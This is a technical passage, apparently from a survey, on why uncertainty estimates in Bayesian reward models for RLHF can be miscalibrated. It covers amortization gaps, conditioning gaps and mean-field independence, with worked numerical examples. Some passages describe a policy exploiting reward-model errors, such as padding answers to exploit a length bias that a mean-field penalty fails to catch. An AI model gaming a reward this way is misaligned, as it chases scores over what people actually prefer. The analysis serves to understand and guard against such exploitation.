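Let $x$ be the observed data and $\mathcal L[q]$ the ELBO for a distribution $q$. Let $q_\phi$ be the network's output for $x$, and $q^*$ the member of the same family with the highest ELBO for that $x$. Adding and subtracting $\mathcal L[q^*]$ gives

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal L[q_\phi] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal L[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal L[q^*] - \mathcal L[q_\phi]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

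By the ELBO identity, the approximation gap is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^* \,\|\, p(z \mid x))$, and the amortization gap is the additional divergence from using $q_\phi$ instead of $q^*$. Both gaps are nonnegative.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps in variational autoencoders (VAEs). In a VAE, an encoder reads an image and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of a latent vector, and a decoder turns the vector back into pixel probabilities. They estimated three quantities:

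- **The ELBO of the encoder's output.** They averaged over 5,000 samples from that output.
- **The ELBO of the best fit.** They ignored the encoder, started from the prior, and adjusted the distribution by gradient ascent for one image at a time until the ELBO stopped improving.
- **The log-likelihood $\log p(x)$.** They took the higher of two lower bounds, one of which moves samples from the prior to the posterior through 10,000 intermediate distributions. On simulated images, where they could also compute an upper bound, the two bounds were within 0.1 nats for the two simpler datasets and 1 nat for CIFAR.

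They compared a normal distribution with independent coordinates with a more flexible family that passes normal samples through further neural networks. The gaps below are in nats per image:

| Training images | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Independent normal | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Independent normal | 3.06 | 4.22 |
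| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, reduced to 3 bits per pixel) | Independent normal | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the harder datasets, most of the error came from the encoder. The flexible family removed nearly all of the approximation gap on CIFAR but slightly increased the amortization gap. A wider encoder, with 500 units per layer instead of 200, reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST.

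Each row of the table comes from a separately trained VAE, so the exact posteriors also differ between rows. To hold the posteriors fixed, Cremer and colleagues froze one MNIST decoder and trained new encoders without hidden layers. With the independent normal family, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap was 1.91 nats.

A small approximation gap can also come from the decoder adapting to the variational family. The best independent normal distribution was 24.6 nats from the exact posterior in the MNIST model trained with the flexible family, but 1.4 nats away in the model trained with independent normals. Training had shaped the second model's decoder so that independent normals could closely match its posteriors. A reward model's decoder also trains jointly with its encoder, so a small gap could mean that the model has learned a posterior that is easy to fit, even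 if it describes people's preferences poorly.

### From nats to widths

A gap in nats does not determine the error in the width, which is what a pessimistic penalty uses. Suppose the exact posterior of a reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the network outputs mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the approximation gap is zero and the amortization gap has the same formula as InfoRM's KL term for one coordinate, $\tfrac12(m^2 + s^2 - 1) - \log s$. Very different mistakes give the same value:

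| Network's mean | Network's standard deviation | Amortization gap (nats) | Coverage of the 90% interval | Variance penalty at β = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 59% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1.61 | 0.32 | 99% | 2.59 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.32 | 79% | 1.00 |

The penalty is too small in one case and more than 2.5 times its correct size in another. Independence assumptions tend to make the best member of the variational family too narrow, but the amortization error can make the approximation narrower or wider.

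In the VAEs of Cremer and colleagues, the amortization gap is a total over 50 latent coordinates. If it came entirely from standard deviations that were too small by the same factor, each would be about 16 percent too small on MNIST, where the gap is 1.34 nats, and 70 percent too small on CIFAR, where it is 37.47 nats. The same totals could equally come from errors in the means, or from large errors in a few coordinates. In a reward model, only errors in directions that affect the score would matter.

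### Inputs outside the training set

The first table gives gaps only for images the encoder was trained on. A policy's responses are new to the reward model, so the gap on unseen inputs is more relevant. Cremer and colleagues tracked this gap on Fashion-MNIST and found that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. The approximation gap was about the same for training and validation images.

A larger encoder helps on training images but can do harm on new ones. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) found that the sum of the two gaps on MNIST test images rose from 8.54 to 11.32 nats with a larger encoder. Adding random noise to the encoder's input during training, which makes its output change more smoothly from one image to the next, lowered the sum to 6.34 nats. The noise also lowered the sum from 28.90 to 23.40 nats on a dataset of object silhouettes,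 but it did not help on handwritten characters from many alphabets (12.03 nats without noise and 12.56 with it).

Their analysis of this smoothing assumes that the family contains the exact posteriors and that the encoder can represent any function. The best encoder under input noise then computes a weighted average of the posteriors of the training inputs, with more weight on nearby ones. For normal distributions, the averaged quantities include the precision, $1/s^2$. An average can't be lower than the smallest value averaged, so the stated width never exceeds the largest width in the training set. If the training widths range from 0.3 to 0.6, an input unlike anything in the data also gets a width between 0.3 and 0.6. A pessimistic penalty based on that width would therefore be too small for responses unlike the training data, which need a large penalty.

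Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, isolated the encoder's contribution to overfitting. They trained a VAE on MNIST for 1,000 epochs, and its loss on test images rose as it overfitted. They then froze the decoder and refitted the encoder on the test images. With the refitted encoder, the test loss rose only marginally over the 1,000 epochs, so most of the overfitting had been in the encoder. They also point out that a more flexible variational family need not help, since it improves the fit to the training data, which does not necessarily make the encoder more accurate on new data.

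Their remedy is to train the encoder on an equal mixture of real images and images generated by the decoder. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*, instead trained VAEs on images from a diffusion model, a stronger image generator, fitted to the same training set. This narrowed the amortization gap on test images. Adding parameters to the layers next to the latent vector also helped, while adding them elsewhere hurt. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the small changes to an image that most alter the encoder's output. Overfitted encoders are more vulnerable to this search, which resembles optimizing a policy to find responses with a high pessimistic reward.

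These remedies are hard to apply to a reward model. A generated image is the observed data, so it provides all the data needed to compute an ELBO. A developer can sample any number of responses from a policy, but each response provides no evidence about its reward until somebody compares it with another.

### When one network can match separate fits

Margossian and Blei worked out when the amortization gap can be zero in *Amortized Variational Inference*, a 2023 paper with the same main title as the 2022 review. They treat amortization as an interpolation problem. Let $\nu_n^*$ be the best parameters for observation $x_n$ when fitted separately. To close the gap, the inference network $f$ must satisfy $f(x_n) = \nu_n^*$ for every $n$, which is impossible if two identical observations need different parameters.

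They prove that a suitable function exists for models of the form

$$p(\theta)\prod_n p(z_n \mid \theta)\,p(x_n \mid z_n, \theta),$$

in which each observation depends on its own latent variable and on parameters $\theta$ shared by all. For example, let $x_n$ be normal with mean $\theta + \tau z_n$ and variance $\sigma^2$, with a flat prior on $\theta$ and a standard normal prior on $z_n$. The best mean for $z_n$ is $\frac{\tau}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}(x_n - \bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average observation, and the best variance is the same for all $n$. A network needs to learn only three numbers, however many observations there are.

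Outside this class, a suitable function generally does not exist. In a hidden Markov model, where each latent variable depends on the previous one, every observation affects every latent variable differently, so a network that reads only part of the sequence generally cannot match the separate fits, whatever its size. Where a suitable function exists, fairly small networks learned it. With 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, an encoder with 64 units per layer reached the same ELBO as separate fits. Margossian and Blei leave open how accurate such a network is on held-out data.

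In a reward model, each comparison involves the latent variables of two responses. If each response appears in only one comparison, the pair can count as a single observation and the model has the required form. But that observation includes the label, and the encoders of InfoRM, BNRM and VRM take only text as input. When two annotators disagree about a pair, the encoder therefore gives the same output for both labels, even though their exact posteriors differ.

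Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, call the resulting error the conditioning gap. Let $C$ be what the encoder sees and $\bar C$ what it does not. The distribution that maximizes the average ELBO is

$$q(z) \propto \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\bar C \mid C}\big[\log p(z \mid C, \bar C)\big]\Big).$$

The correct posterior given $C$ alone averages the full posteriors, whereas this formula averages their logarithms. A value of $z$ that is very improbable under even one full posterior becomes improbable in the result, so the result is often too narrow.

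Their example has a latent variable $z$ with a standard normal prior and an observation $x$ that is normal with mean $az$ and variance 0.1. The encoder does not receive $x$ as input, so its correct output is the prior, with variance 1. Maximizing the average ELBO instead gives a variance of $1/(1+10a^2)$, which is 0.1 at $a = \sqrt{0.9}$. (The published formula has 100 in place of 10, apparently by mistake.) This variance would be correct if the encoder received $x$, but without $x$ its 90 percent intervals contain the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

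A single preference label carries much less information, so the effect is smaller. For a reward difference with a standard normal prior and two responses equally likely to win, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.91 instead of the correct value of 1. With a KL weight of 0.1, it gives 0.55.

One could measure the gap on labelled training pairs for InfoRM, BNRM's factors and VRM by fitting the latent variables of each pair separately. This would combine the amortization gap and the conditioning gap. ICRM doesn't need a separate fit, because its optimum has an exact formula. BNRM's global weights have no amortization gap, because training fits their distribution directly. AVA's loss adds terms with freely chosen weights to its bound, so any gap would also depend on those weights.

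The amortization gap is not a useful measure for a response that nobody has compared. The exact posterior of such a response's latent variables is the prior, so any encoder that uses the text has a positive gap. If the unknown were the reward function itself, the gap would also be a sensible measure for new responses, because one could check the network's output against a separate calculation from the same comparisons.

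### Refinement needs a label

One way to shrink the amortization gap is to treat the network's output as a first guess. Semi-amortized methods start from the encoder's parameters $\lambda_0$ and take a few gradient steps on the ELBO for the input at hand:

$$\lambda_{i+1} = \lambda_i + \alpha\,\nabla_\lambda\, \mathcal L(\lambda_i).$$

Ordinary refinement keeps only the last distribution. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps a sample from every step, weights each one by $p(x,z)/q(z)$, and uses the weighted average to train the decoder. On photographs of house numbers, the test log-likelihood was −2,203 for a standard VAE, −2,074 with ordinary refinement and −2,060 with the buffered version. The gains were small on handwritten characters, where the standard VAE scored −89.8, ordinary refinement −89.7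 and the buffered version −88.8.

Every refinement step requires $p(x,z)$, the joint probability of the latent variable and the observed data. An image model's data are the image itself, which is available at test time, but a reward model's data are labels, and a policy's new response has none. Without labels, the ELBO loses its fit term and keeps only the KL term, $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, which refinement maximizes by moving $q$ towards the prior. This would gradually erase everything the reward model had learned about the response. For example, if the encoder outputs a mean of 2 for a latent coordinate with a standard normal prior, each step of size 0.1 removes a tenth of the current mean, leaving 0.24 after 20 steps.

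Refinement could help if someone labelled the new response first, but labelling every response in a training run would remove the need for a reward model. Margossian and Blei suggest a less demanding, diagnostic use of separate fits, which is to run a few steps after training and see whether the ELBO improves. For reward models, this check works only on labelled pairs.

### Networks tested against known parameters

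In many sciences, researchers have a simulator that turns parameters $\theta$ into data $x$ but no formula for the likelihood. Simulation-based inference draws parameters from a prior, runs the simulator, and trains a network on the resulting pairs $(\theta, x)$. In one standard method, the network outputs a distribution $q(\theta \mid x)$, and training maximizes the average of $\log q(\theta \mid x)$ over these pairs.

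This objective directly favors correct widths, since a normal output with variance $s^2$ does best on average when $s^2$ equals the variance $v$ of the network's errors. Simulation-based inference is the easier case because reward models never train on true rewards. Overconfidence in simulation-based inference is therefore a warning that reward models may be overconfident too, but good calibration there would not imply that reward models are well calibrated.

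In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested amortized and other methods on seven problems, including epidemics, predator and prey populations, and gravitational waves. They trained each method on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. For the amortized methods, they measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulated datasets. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worse with small training sets and sometimes persisted with large ones.

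The amortized methods were less prone to overconfidence than the others. This is some evidence that amortization is not the cause, although several of the other methods also differ in that they choose new simulations based on their current posterior. Hermans and colleagues suggest that an overconfident early round can then steer later simulations away from plausible parameters. Retraining a reward model on responses from the policy it trains carries a similar risk. If the model scores a kind of response too low with little uncertainty, the policy stops producing such responses and no new comparisons correct the mistake.

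Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage above that of a single network, though sometimes not by enough. The variance of the averaged posterior is the mean of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. If each network's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.5, and their means also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the averaged posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71. Training each network on a random resample of the data helped less reliably, possibly because each network was then trained on fewer distinct examples.

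Hermans and colleagues would accept posteriors that are too wide, since wrongly excluding a true value does more harm in science than failing to exclude a false one. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) takes the same position and describes avoiding overconfidence as a more realistic goal than an exact posterior. The guarantee for pessimistic policies is similarly asymmetric, because too large a penalty on the policy's own responses reduces performance somewhat, while too small a penalty invalidates the bound.

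Coverage has to be checked one interval at a time. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a test of the whole distribution:

1. Draw a true value $\tilde\theta$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from $\tilde\theta$.
3. Run the inference method on the dataset and draw $L$ samples from its posterior.
4. Count how many samples are below $\tilde\theta$. This rank is a whole number from 0 to $L$.
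5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posterior is exact, the true value and the samples come from the same distribution given the data, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the samples and the histogram is flat. A posterior that is too narrow puts too many true values at the extreme ranks, which gives a ∪ shape. One that is too wide gives a ∩ shape, and a bias tilts the histogram to one side. For example, if the exact posterior is normal and the approximation has half the correct standard deviation, then with many samples per dataset about 26 percent of true values rank in the lowest tenth and another 26 percent in the highest. An exact posterior would put 10 percent in each.

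A method that ignores the data and always returns the prior also produces a flat histogram. The test averages over the prior, and Talts and colleagues stress that it guarantees nothing for any single dataset. It could therefore miss a small group of badly overrated responses, just as average coverage can.

The procedure would also take a lot of compute for most reward models. An inference network trained on a simulator takes a whole dataset as input, so each repetition needs only one more pass. For InfoRM, BNRM and VRM, each repetition would require drawing a new reward function, simulating labels for all the comparisons and retraining the reward model. ICRM is an exception because it takes its demonstrations as input. One could draw many artificial standards of judgment, write demonstrations for each and rank the true preference probabilities within ICRM's Beta distributions without retraining.

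### Inputs the simulator would not produce

Hermans and colleagues assumed that the simulator was correct. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, warns that when real data differ from the simulations, a network can drift away from the model's posterior and output something that reflects its training distribution instead. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) calls inferences on such data "arbitrarily wrong". Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower method that samples from a posterior by repeatedly evaluating the model's own probabilities, still targets the model's posterior when the data are unusual.

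That paper's remedy uses real data whose true parameters are unknown. By Bayes' rule, $p(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)/p(\theta \mid x)$ equals $p(x)$ for every $\theta$. If the ratio varies with $\theta$ when the network's posterior replaces the exact one, the network's posterior is wrong, so training can penalize the variation. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) also uses observations with unknown parameters. Its method trains the network together with an explicit model of how reality differs from the simulator, and it outperformed earlier methods on several measures.

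Both methods need each new observation to contain information about the unknown parameters. Under the model, a new response without a comparison contains no information about its reward, so the likelihood is the same for every reward. The consistency check would then push the network's output to the prior, as refinement does.

A wrong likelihood causes a different error, which exact computation does not fix. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, notes that more data reduce the influence of a prior but generally cannot remove the effect of a wrong likelihood. If annotators tend to pick the longer answer whatever its quality, a Bradley-Terry model that attributes every choice to quality will become more and more certain of a reward that is too high for long answers, even if its amortization gap is zero.

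Unusual inputs can sometimes be detected. BayesFlow compares the network's internal summary of a new dataset with its summaries of the training simulations and flags outliers, much as InfoRM flags responses far from those of the starting policy. Such a flag can identify responses whose stated width is unreliable, but it does not give the correct width.

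## How independence assumptions distort reward uncertainty

An inference network with no amortization gap is still limited by the family of distributions it outputs. InfoRM, BNRM and VRM treat the latent features of a response as independent of one another, and AVA gives each token's reward a separate distribution. This mean-field approximation saves a lot of computation, because 1,000 correlated quantities have about 500,000 covariances in addition to their 1,000 variances. But errors in a learned reward are seldom independent. For example, a reward model that overvalues length overrates every long response.

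### Variances that are too small

Suppose the exact posterior over several rewards is normal, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The inverse, $\Lambda = \Sigma^{-1}$, is the precision matrix. Let $q$ be a product of independent normal distributions with means $m_i$ and variances $s_i^2$. Apart from a constant,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \tfrac12 (m-\mu)^\top \Lambda\, (m-\mu) + \tfrac12 \sum_i \big(\Lambda_{ii}\, s_i^2 - \log s_i^2\big).$$

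The first term is smallest at $m = \mu$, so the means are exact. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i^2$ to zero gives

$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}.$$

*Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (Turner and Sahani, 2011) gives an early statement of this solution. The conditional variance $1/\Lambda_{ii}$ is the uncertainty that would remain about reward $i$ if all the other rewards were known exactly. Those rewards are also uncertain, so the correct variance is at least as large.

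For two rewards with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the formula gives $s^2 = \sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. At $\rho = 0.9$, each standard deviation shrinks to 0.44 of the correct value. The sum and the difference of the two rewards go wrong in opposite directions (taking $\sigma = 1$):

| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field ÷ exact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each reward | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
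| Sum | 3.80 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.90 |

For any $\rho$, the ratio is $1-\rho$ for the sum and $1+\rho$ for the difference. The sum and difference of independent quantities always have the same variance, so no choice of $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ can get both right.

### Errors that add up across a policy

Learning from comparisons creates correlations of this kind. Suppose the rewards of two responses to the same prompt have independent normal priors with variance 1, and treat the comparisons between them as a measurement of the reward difference with error variance 1/9. The rewards then have a posterior correlation of 0.9. The correct posterior standard deviation of each reward is 0.73, but the mean-field approximation gives 0.32. As comparisons accumulate, the mean-field value falls towards zero, while the correct value falls only to about 0.71, because comparisons contain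 no information about the average of the two rewards.

This does little harm when the policy chooses between those two responses, because their common level cancels and the mean-field approximation overstates the uncertainty of the difference. The danger comes from errors that many prompts share. If a policy learns to give longer answers to 100 prompts and the reward model overvalues length, it overstates the gain in reward on all 100. Suppose each estimated gain has a standard deviation of 1 and each pair of gains has a correlation of 0.9. The average gain then has a standard deviation of 0.95, since the errors barely cancel. The mean-field approximation gives each gain a standard deviation of 0.32 and the average a standard deviation of 0.032, which is 30 times too small.

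AVA's total reward for a response has a similar problem because it sums token rewards. If 100 token rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.1, adding their variances gives a total standard deviation of 1. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the correct figure is 7.1.

Applying a pessimistic penalty to each response separately avoids part of this error. The average of the individual standard deviations is never smaller than the standard deviation of the average, whatever the correlations, so a penalty based on correct individual standard deviations would be cautious enough. But the mean-field approximation underestimates even the individual standard deviations. In the example with 100 prompts, a penalty proportional to the variance would be about a tenth of its correct size.

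Raising the penalty's coefficient would correct a uniform tenfold error, but independence can also produce a ranking error. Suppose the reward is $w_1$ times a response's length plus $w_2$ times its level of detail, both relative to the average, and longer answers in the training data were always more detailed to the same degree. The comparisons then measure only $w_1 + w_2$. With the same prior and error variances as before, the exact and mean-field variances are:

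| Response | Exact reward variance | Mean-field reward variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| One unit longer, one unit more detailed | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| One unit longer, one unit less detailed | 2.0 | 0.2 |

A policy that pads its answers moves towards the second type of response, where the correct variance is 19 times as large. The mean-field penalty is the same for both types, so it does not discourage padding.

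### What an independent approximation can preserve

*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that, for normal posteriors, the mean-field solution never overstates an individual variance and understates at least one if any of the variables are correlated. The paper also studies entropy, which measures the overall spread of a distribution. When every pair of variables has the same correlation $\varepsilon$, each mean-field variance approaches $1-\varepsilon$ times the correct value as the number of variables grows, but the error in entropy per variable approaches zero. This is because the smaller variances reduce the spread, the missing correlations increase it, and the two effects nearly cancel.

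Margossian and Saul show that this entropy error equals the approximation gap, the KL divergence that training minimizes. For the 100 gains with correlation 0.9, the gap is 2.9 nats in total. If the gains were independent in the exact posterior, standard deviations this inaccurate would produce a gap of 70 nats. A small approximation gap per variable is therefore little evidence that the standard deviations are accurate.

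A different training objective could make the individual variances correct, but only by getting something else wrong. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, proved that an independent approximation to a correlated distribution can match at most one of three quantities: the individual variances, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance matrix. (For normal distributions, matching the determinant is the same as matching the entropy.) The theorem holds however one chooses the approximation. For two rewards with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the options are:

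| Quantity matched | Each variance (exact 1.00) | Variance of sum (exact 3.80) | Variance of difference (exact 0.20) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Precisions | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Determinant | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Variances | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Posteriors from Bradley-Terry comparisons are not exactly normal, so these results are only a guide to what happens in a reward model. In experiments with non-normal distributions, Margossian and Saul found that the mean-field approximation overstated some individual variances, although it understated them on average. Margossian and colleagues tested a predicted ranking of several training objectives by the size of the variances they produce. The ranking held for three of six models, including a logistic regression, which is the closest of the six to a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward.

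### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

The linear examples assume known features. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights are unknown, and a distribution over them implies a distribution over the output for every input. A penalty depends only on the distribution over outputs, so treating the weights as independent could still be good enough.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that they are not good enough in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. If the first layer is fixed and the output weights $w_i$ are independent, the output variance is

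$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\, h_i(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the value of hidden unit $i$ and $b$ is a constant added to the output. Each $h_i(x)^2$ is a convex function of the input, so the variance at a point between two others can't exceed the larger of the variances at those two. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can cancel the variance where there are data and leave it large in between.

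Uncertainty in the first layer loosens this limit only slightly. On certain lines through input space, the variance at an intermediate point is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of training data on such a line, it can be at most 0.14 between them, however far apart they are. Changing the prior or the training method does not remove the limit. In a comparison by Foong and colleagues, the uncertainty from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that closely approximates the exact posterior, rose markedly between the clusters.

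For example, a reward model's training comparisons might include full answers to dangerous requests and outright refusals, but few partial answers. The model's uncertainty about full answers and refusals could be justifiably low, and a mean-field approximation could make its uncertainty about partial answers almost as low.

Language models have many more layers, and Foong and colleagues proved that this limit disappears with two hidden layers. If such a network is wide enough, it can match any continuous mean and variance function as closely as desired. However, training did not find these solutions in their experiments. Between the clusters, the networks' standard deviations were often about a tenth of the reference values, and adding layers did not help. Even when training started from weights that gave suitable uncertainty between the clusters, maximizing the ELBO removed it. This suggests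 that the objective is at least partly responsible, since the optimizer started from a good solution. The theorem also does not cover covariances between outputs, which the uncertainty of a reward difference depends on.

Their active learning experiment tested whether the uncertainty ranks inputs correctly, which a pessimistic penalty also requires. Each model started with five labelled examples from a dataset on ship engines and 50 times requested the label of the example with the largest stated variance. The reference model was a Gaussian process, the limit of an infinitely wide network, for which exact inference is possible. The figures below are prediction errors on test data, where always predicting the average would score about 1:

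| Model | Examples chosen by uncertainty | Examples chosen at random |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gaussian process, one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field network, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Gaussian process, four hidden layers | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field network, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |

When the mean-field network had one hidden layer, selecting examples by its uncertainty worked much worse than selecting them at random, because this method repeatedly chose examples at the edges of the data and missed whole clusters near the center. With four hidden layers, it worked about as well as random selection.

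*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the standard train-test splits of a popular group of regression datasets do not adequately test for this failure. A random split puts most test examples close to training examples, where uncertainty is easiest to estimate correctly.

### Wide networks that revert to the prior

Independent weights can also make the uncertainty too large. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker et al., 2022) studies networks with an odd activation function, one for which negating the input negates the output. As the hidden layers get wider, the mean and variance of the best mean-field approximation's output approach those of the prior, whatever the data.

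The proof relies on the KL term. The best approximation's ELBO is at least as high as the prior's, so its KL divergence can't exceed the improvement in fit, which has a limit that does not depend on width. The KL divergence limits the combined size of all the mean weights. The network divides the sum over its $M$ hidden units by $\sqrt{M}$ to keep the prior's output at a reasonable scale, so the maximum change in the mean output shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. In an experiment with two data points, at −1 and +1, the mean prediction stayed within about 0.01 of the prior's zero once the network had more than 1,000 hidden units. The exact posterior does not revert to the prior in this way as the network widens.

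The result covers logistic likelihoods, which the Bradley-Terry model uses, but not ReLU networks. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a very wide ReLU network does learn from the data. But wider mean-field networks fitted the data worse in all their experiments, including those with ReLU.

A reward model that reverted to its prior would give every response the same mean score, so developers would notice. They usually address poor fit by reducing the KL weight, and Coker and colleagues suggest that this may work because it offsets the excessive pull towards the prior. But a KL weight below 1 also makes the exact solution too narrow, so a developer who tunes the weight for accuracy may correct the mean predictions while making the uncertainty estimates worse.

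### Whether depth makes correlations unnecessary

The main defence of independent weights is *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020), which argues that a deep network can produce correlated effects from independent weights because paths through the network share weights. For example, one input might affect the output through the product $ab$ and another through $ac$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the two products have a correlation of 0.44. Farquhar and colleagues prove that in a linear network with three layers of independent weights, every pair of entries in the combined weight matrix can be correlated.

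They also prove that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate any reasonably smooth distribution over outputs. However, they note that the network may need extremely wide layers, that the required weights may have a very low ELBO, and that training is not guaranteed to find them. The results of Coker and colleagues make the first two problems more serious, because the best mean-field solution can revert to the prior in very wide networks.

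The experiments partially support the argument. In networks with about 1,000 weights, Farquhar and colleagues sampled from the exact posterior and fitted one normal distribution with correlations and one without. The loss from leaving out the correlations was large in shallow networks and fell rapidly with depth. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a mean-field network with three layers showed significant uncertainty between clusters of data, while one with a single layer showed little. The three-layer network still showed less uncertainty there than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave.

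Farquhar and colleagues compiled published results on ImageNet, a large image classification dataset, and concluded that correlations matter much less in large models. Accuracy was similar with and without correlations, but results were mixed for calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For a method called SWAG, including some correlations reduced calibration error from 0.046 to 0.020 in one deep network and from 0.057 to 0.028 in another. In a comparison of two other methods, the one with independent weights had the lower error, 0.029 against 0.080, but those methods also differed in other ways.

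The argument from depth also requires random weights in several layers. If only the final layer's weights are random, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the example of length and detail, and the many fixed layers below cannot create correlations between the final weights. Training may still find features whose weights are closer to independent. BNRM's global weights form a single layer of this kind, and BNRM gives them a distribution with no correlations.

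### Corrections and their costs

Choosing better coordinates can correct this distortion with little computation. In the example of length and detail, the sum and difference of the two weights are independent, so a mean-field approximation to those two quantities is exact. For a linear reward with many features, the weights along the principal directions of the feature differences in the comparisons are roughly independent.

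A full covariance matrix removes the independence assumption, but its size depends on how many weights are random. For 1,024 weights in a final layer, it has 524,800 distinct entries, which is small compared with the size of a language model. For one layer that connects 4,096 units to another 4,096, it has about 140 trillion. BNRM would also need a different family of distributions, because its weights can't be negative.

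A low-rank covariance is a compromise that adds a few shared directions to the independent variances. In the example of length and detail, one such direction is enough to reproduce the exact posterior. With many features, the approximation must include the directions that the comparisons tested least, because a penalty matters most there. Structured covariances also slow training, and Farquhar and colleagues report that even efficient versions more than double the time per pass through the data.

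An amortized network can also output correlations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) computes them from the similarity of learned embeddings because its data, like comparisons, do not determine the common level of the values.

One can correct the approximation's variances after training instead of changing the approximation itself. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the most probable weights and can keep their correlations. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* found that a version that treats the network as linear near those weights gave far better uncertainty estimates between clusters of data than mean-field inference. However, this version is harder to apply to large networks.

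Linear response estimates the covariances between rewards from how the mean-field means respond to a small change in the log posterior. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) develops the method in a general form. If one adds $\alpha r_A$ to the log posterior, the rate at which the mean of each reward changes with $\alpha$ equals its covariance with $r_A$. For normal posteriors the mean-field means are exact, so their rates of change, and therefore the estimated covariances, are exact too.

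With two rewards of variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the added term first raises the mean of A by $0.19\alpha$, in line with the mean-field variance. The best mean for B then rises by 0.9 times as much, which raises the best mean for A by a further 0.81 times the original change, and so on. The total is

$$0.19\,\alpha\,(1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots) = \alpha,$$

which recovers the correct variance of 1. In practice, a single linear system involving the second derivatives of the KL divergence gives the answer directly. For a final layer with 1,024 weights and two parameters per weight, that means a matrix with 2,048 rows, which a developer could factorize once and reuse for every response. For all the weights of a language model it would be impractical.

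The method fails where the mean-field means are wrong. *Fast Variational Bayes for Large Spatial Data* (2025) rules it out for several parameters of its spatial models for this reason. The method also recovers the covariance of whatever posterior the training objective defines, so if the KL weight is below 1, the corrected widths are still too small.

Using a different divergence changes the approximation's variances but not its independence assumption. Minimizing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ instead of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ gives the correct individual variances for a normal posterior, but it requires averages over the exact posterior, which variational inference is meant to avoid. Rényi divergences, a family that lies between the two, give intermediate variances. Margossian and colleagues note that sampling estimates of these divergences become very noisy with many variables. They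 also found that objectives comparing the slopes of the two log densities can drive some variances to zero or infinity with as few as three correlated variables. Under any of these objectives, the approximation still treats the length and detail weights as independent, so the padded and detailed answers still get the same width.

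## Tests against a known posterior in small decision problems

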